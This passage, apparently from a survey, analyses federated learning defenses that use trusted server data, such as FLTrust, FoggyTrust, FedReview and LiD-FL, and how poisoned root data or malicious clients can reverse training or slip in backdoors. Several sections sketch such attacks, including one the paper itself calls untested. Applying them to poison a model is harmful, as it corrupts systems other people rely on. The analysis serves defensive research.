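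The operator can also limit the influence of all trusted data combined, for example by distributing part of each round's weight according to trust scores and dividing the rest equally among the clients. Suppose honest clients all send the same update and malicious clients send its exact opposite. With clean root data, malicious clients get only their portion of the equally divided weight. With a reversed g0, they also get all the weight distributed according to trust scores. The table shows what share of clients can be malicious before the model moves the wrong way.

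| Weight distributed by trust scores | Limit with clean root data | Limit with a reversed g0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 37.5% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |

Protecting against corrupt root data thus weakens protection against malicious clients. Above 50%, one malicious client and a reversed g0 are enough to reverse the direction of the model's training. These figures apply to an attack on overall accuracy and assume that the server sets the common length from a typical client update instead of g0. A backdoor needs far less than a majority of the weight, so even a modest equal share could allow one.

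### Agreement among websites

Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar vote for web data. A downloader could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. They compare this to reaching agreement in a blockchain and leave the details open, because these depend on how training uses the content.

The main difficulty is again that the sources may not be independent. Fifty news sites may show the same photograph because they all got it from one agency. Attackers can also buy domains cheaply, so requiring three sites may only triple their costs. Matching resized copies requires perceptual hashes, which an attacker can fool. The rule also favors widely copied pictures, which may look quite unlike the ones on clients' phones.

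For a small trusted dataset, the operator could tighten the rule by requiring sites with different owners who acquired their domains before the project began. Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs, like those that record website security certificates, so that a compromised maintainer cannot secretly send one downloader a different list. Such a log would expose a list altered for a single server, but not poison that everyone receives.

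### Several root datasets in FoggyTrust

FoggyTrust uses many root datasets to handle clients whose data differ by region, not to check the datasets against one another. It divides the clients into groups, each with an intermediate server called a fog node. Each node runs FLTrust within its group using its own root dataset, and a central server then combines the groups' updates by averaging or another standard method. On CIFAR-10, when malicious clients used the attack on the trimmed mean, accuracy was 52% with FoggyTrust and 33% with FLTrust. Under the same attack on wildlife photographs from three regions, FoggyTrust reached 60% and FLTrust 43%, but plain averaging did better than both.

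*FoggyTrust* does not test corrupt root data or propose a remedy for it. Each client is scored against only one dataset, so a clean dataset cannot be used to correct the scores from a corrupt one. Splitting confines the false scores to one group but gives the attacker more targets. If each of ten root datasets has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 65% chance that at least one is.

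The final averaging step also provides little protection, because each group's update can be as long as that group's reference update. At k = 9, one completely mislabeled root dataset and a malicious client in that group could cancel the progress of the nine other groups. Capping the length of each group's update would prevent this. A median over the groups would be riskier, because FoggyTrust forms groups where client data differ.

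### Server data combined with robust statistics

Other designs use server data alongside methods that compare clients with one another. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, describe a round with three main steps:

1. The server estimates how much each client's update would lower the loss on its own data and discards the worst half.
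2. It takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and caps its length.
3. It adds the result to the model and trains the model further on its own data.

The geometric median alone can withstand malicious clients only if they are a minority. The table compares it with the full method in settings where clients' data differed moderately.

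| Task and method | Accuracy, no malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, geometric median alone | 86% | 83% | 4% |
| Handwritten characters, full method | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, geometric median alone | 74% | 66% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 72% | 70% | 53% |

The server had only 900 images per task. The character images came from a computer font, and the images for CIFAR-10 came from another photo collection that had no frogs. Training on these images alone gave an accuracy of about 22%, so the method can benefit from a small, unrepresentative set of honest data.

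Two of the steps rely on those data being clean. Poisoned data could make the filter discard honest updates in step 1, as in the earlier ranking examples. Step 3 is more dangerous because it trains the global model on the poisoned data, so the model is poisoned even if every client is honest. The geometric median cannot prevent this because the server applies it before its own training. The server also caps the length of its own update, but it makes a new one in each of 500 to 1,500 rounds. Including the server's update in the geometric median would limit its influence, but would probably also give up some protection against a malicious majority.

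Mai and colleagues also tried a filter that discards every update pointing away from the server's direction. With some settings, the filter eventually rejected the clients' updates and learning stopped. On handwritten characters with no malicious clients, accuracy was 61% with the filter and 85% without it. The server's data were unpoisoned but unrepresentative, so the filter shut out honest clients.

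Another 2026 design restricts where server data count. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use semi-verified mean estimation, which combines a large untrusted sample with a small clean one. The server first removes clients whose gradients look suspicious. It then finds the p directions in which the remaining gradients vary most and computes

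estimate = P·g0 + (I − P)·ḡ

g0 is the gradient from the server's data, and ḡ is the average over the remaining clients. P keeps the part of a gradient that lies in those p directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The reasoning is that attackers cannot move the clients' average far in any direction without increasing the variance there. The server can therefore rely on the clients where variance is low, and it uses its own data where variance is high.

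The method has no fixed limit on the share of malicious clients. Its proven error does not grow with the number of model parameters, but the proof requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which is unrealistic for large models. The tests used 500 clients, 20% or 80% of them malicious, and 50 clean examples. In one test, the method generally did better than Zeno even though the network had about 25,000 parameters, far more than the proof allows for 500 clients.

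Liu, Huang and colleagues assume that the server's gradient is "guaranteed to be unattacked", and nothing else corrects it in the p directions. If the server's data are poisoned, the full error enters the model in those directions but has no effect in the others. Since p was at most 5 in the tests, an attacker who can poison only the dataset may achieve little. An attacker who also controls clients can have them scatter their gradients along the backdoor's direction. The filter tolerates a few directions of high variance, so the server may then take its update in that direction entirely from the poisoned data. This attack follows from the published steps, but the paper does not test it.

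A server can also use trusted data only to choose among the results of other defenses. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) run several defenses in every round and keep the result with the lowest loss on 100 examples held by the server. With 30% to 50% of the 30 clients malicious, attacks reduced accuracy by well under ten percentage points on average. Poisoned examples could make the server choose a backdoored result over a clean one, but only if one of the defenses has let the backdoor through, because the examples don't affect the results themselves.

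### Replacing trusted data with trust in clients

Some designs use no server data at all. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, propose that clients review one another's updates.

Each round, the server sends the updates to randomly chosen clients that did not produce them. These reviewers measure the loss of each updated model on their own data, rank the updates, and count those whose loss is unusually high. The server takes the median of the counts and removes that many updates, starting with those that the most reviewers voted against.

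In tests where 20% of clients were malicious and sent reversed and enlarged updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85%, compared with 10% without a defense and 88% without an attack. The method usually works if fewer than half of the reviewers are malicious. Because the server draws reviewers at random, the share of malicious clients has to be well below half. With 100 clients and ten reviewers, malicious reviewers are a majority in about 0.4% of rounds if 20% of clients are malicious, 4% if 30% are, and 15% if 40% are.

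*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues) tolerates a malicious majority by keeping a list of models instead of one. In each round, a random client trains a random model from the list, and the server adds the result to the list. Every client then votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes. If a fraction γ of the clients is honest, the list needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down. With 40% honest clients, the list holds two models and each vote has three candidates. If the honest clients agree on one, it gets at least 40% of the votes, so it cannot come last and the server keeps it.

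The price is speed. A round makes reliable progress only if the server picks both an honest client and the best model.

| Malicious clients | Models in the list | Minimum chance that a round makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 2 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 4% |

Liu, Shan and colleagues tested all three levels with 35 clients. When 60% of the clients were malicious, a network that reads handwritten characters reached 69% to 75% accuracy under five of the six attacks and at least 60% under the sixth, with either kind of false voting. With each of four older defenses, accuracy fell to 5% or less under at least one attack.

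FedReview and LiD-FL have no server dataset to poison, but both rely on assumptions about clients instead. FedReview needs an honest majority among reviewers, while LiD-FL needs a known minimum share of honest clients with similar data. Without effective account checks, an attacker can create enough accounts to violate either assumption. Honest clients also have no images with the attacker's trigger, so their reviews and votes could easily miss a backdoor. LiD-FL guarantees only that its list of models contains a good one. Clients can use their own data to choose from the list, but an operator who has to release a single model needs some trusted data to choose it.

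### Audit sets and disagreement alarms

With any defense, the operator can keep a separate audit set for measuring the finished model. It should come from a source that supplies none of the trusted data, and a different administrator should control it. The server should never use it to score clients or choose models. Yue and colleagues found that reference data did not always improve a defense, and they suspect that using the same examples in every round caused overfitting. An audit set can become unreliable in the same way if the operator keeps adjusting the defense until the audit results look good.

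An audit set can also help to check the validation dataset. The operator can take a model saved before untrusted clients joined and compare its accuracy on the two datasets. In the earlier example with 5% poison, an honest model would score 85.5% on the validation data and 90% on a clean audit set. A gap like this justifies an inspection, though it could also come from a legitimate difference between the sources or, with small datasets, from chance.

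During training, the server can raise an alarm when most clients' updates conflict with its own data, for example when more than half of the trust scores are zero or the median score drops well below its usual level. It should then keep the previous model until someone investigates. The version of FLTrust in *Federated Art Chase* instead applies the server's own update, g0, when all scores are zero.

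The operator cannot tell from the alarm whether the root data or the clients are at fault. Suppose 80 of 100 clients score 0 and the other 20 score 1. The root data may be clean and the 80 clients malicious, sending reversed updates, or the root data may be corrupt, the 80 clients honest and the other 20 malicious. Only outside evidence, such as a reference update from another source, can distinguish the two cases, because the scores are the same in both. The alarm can also have a harmless cause, such as a change in how people use the app.

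The time of the alarm also doesn't show when the tampering took place. Wrong labels have a stronger effect as the model becomes more confident, so poison present from the first round may not trigger an alarm until much later. Some poison never triggers one. In the earlier backdoor example, honest clients still scored 0.87 while the malicious clients gained weight.
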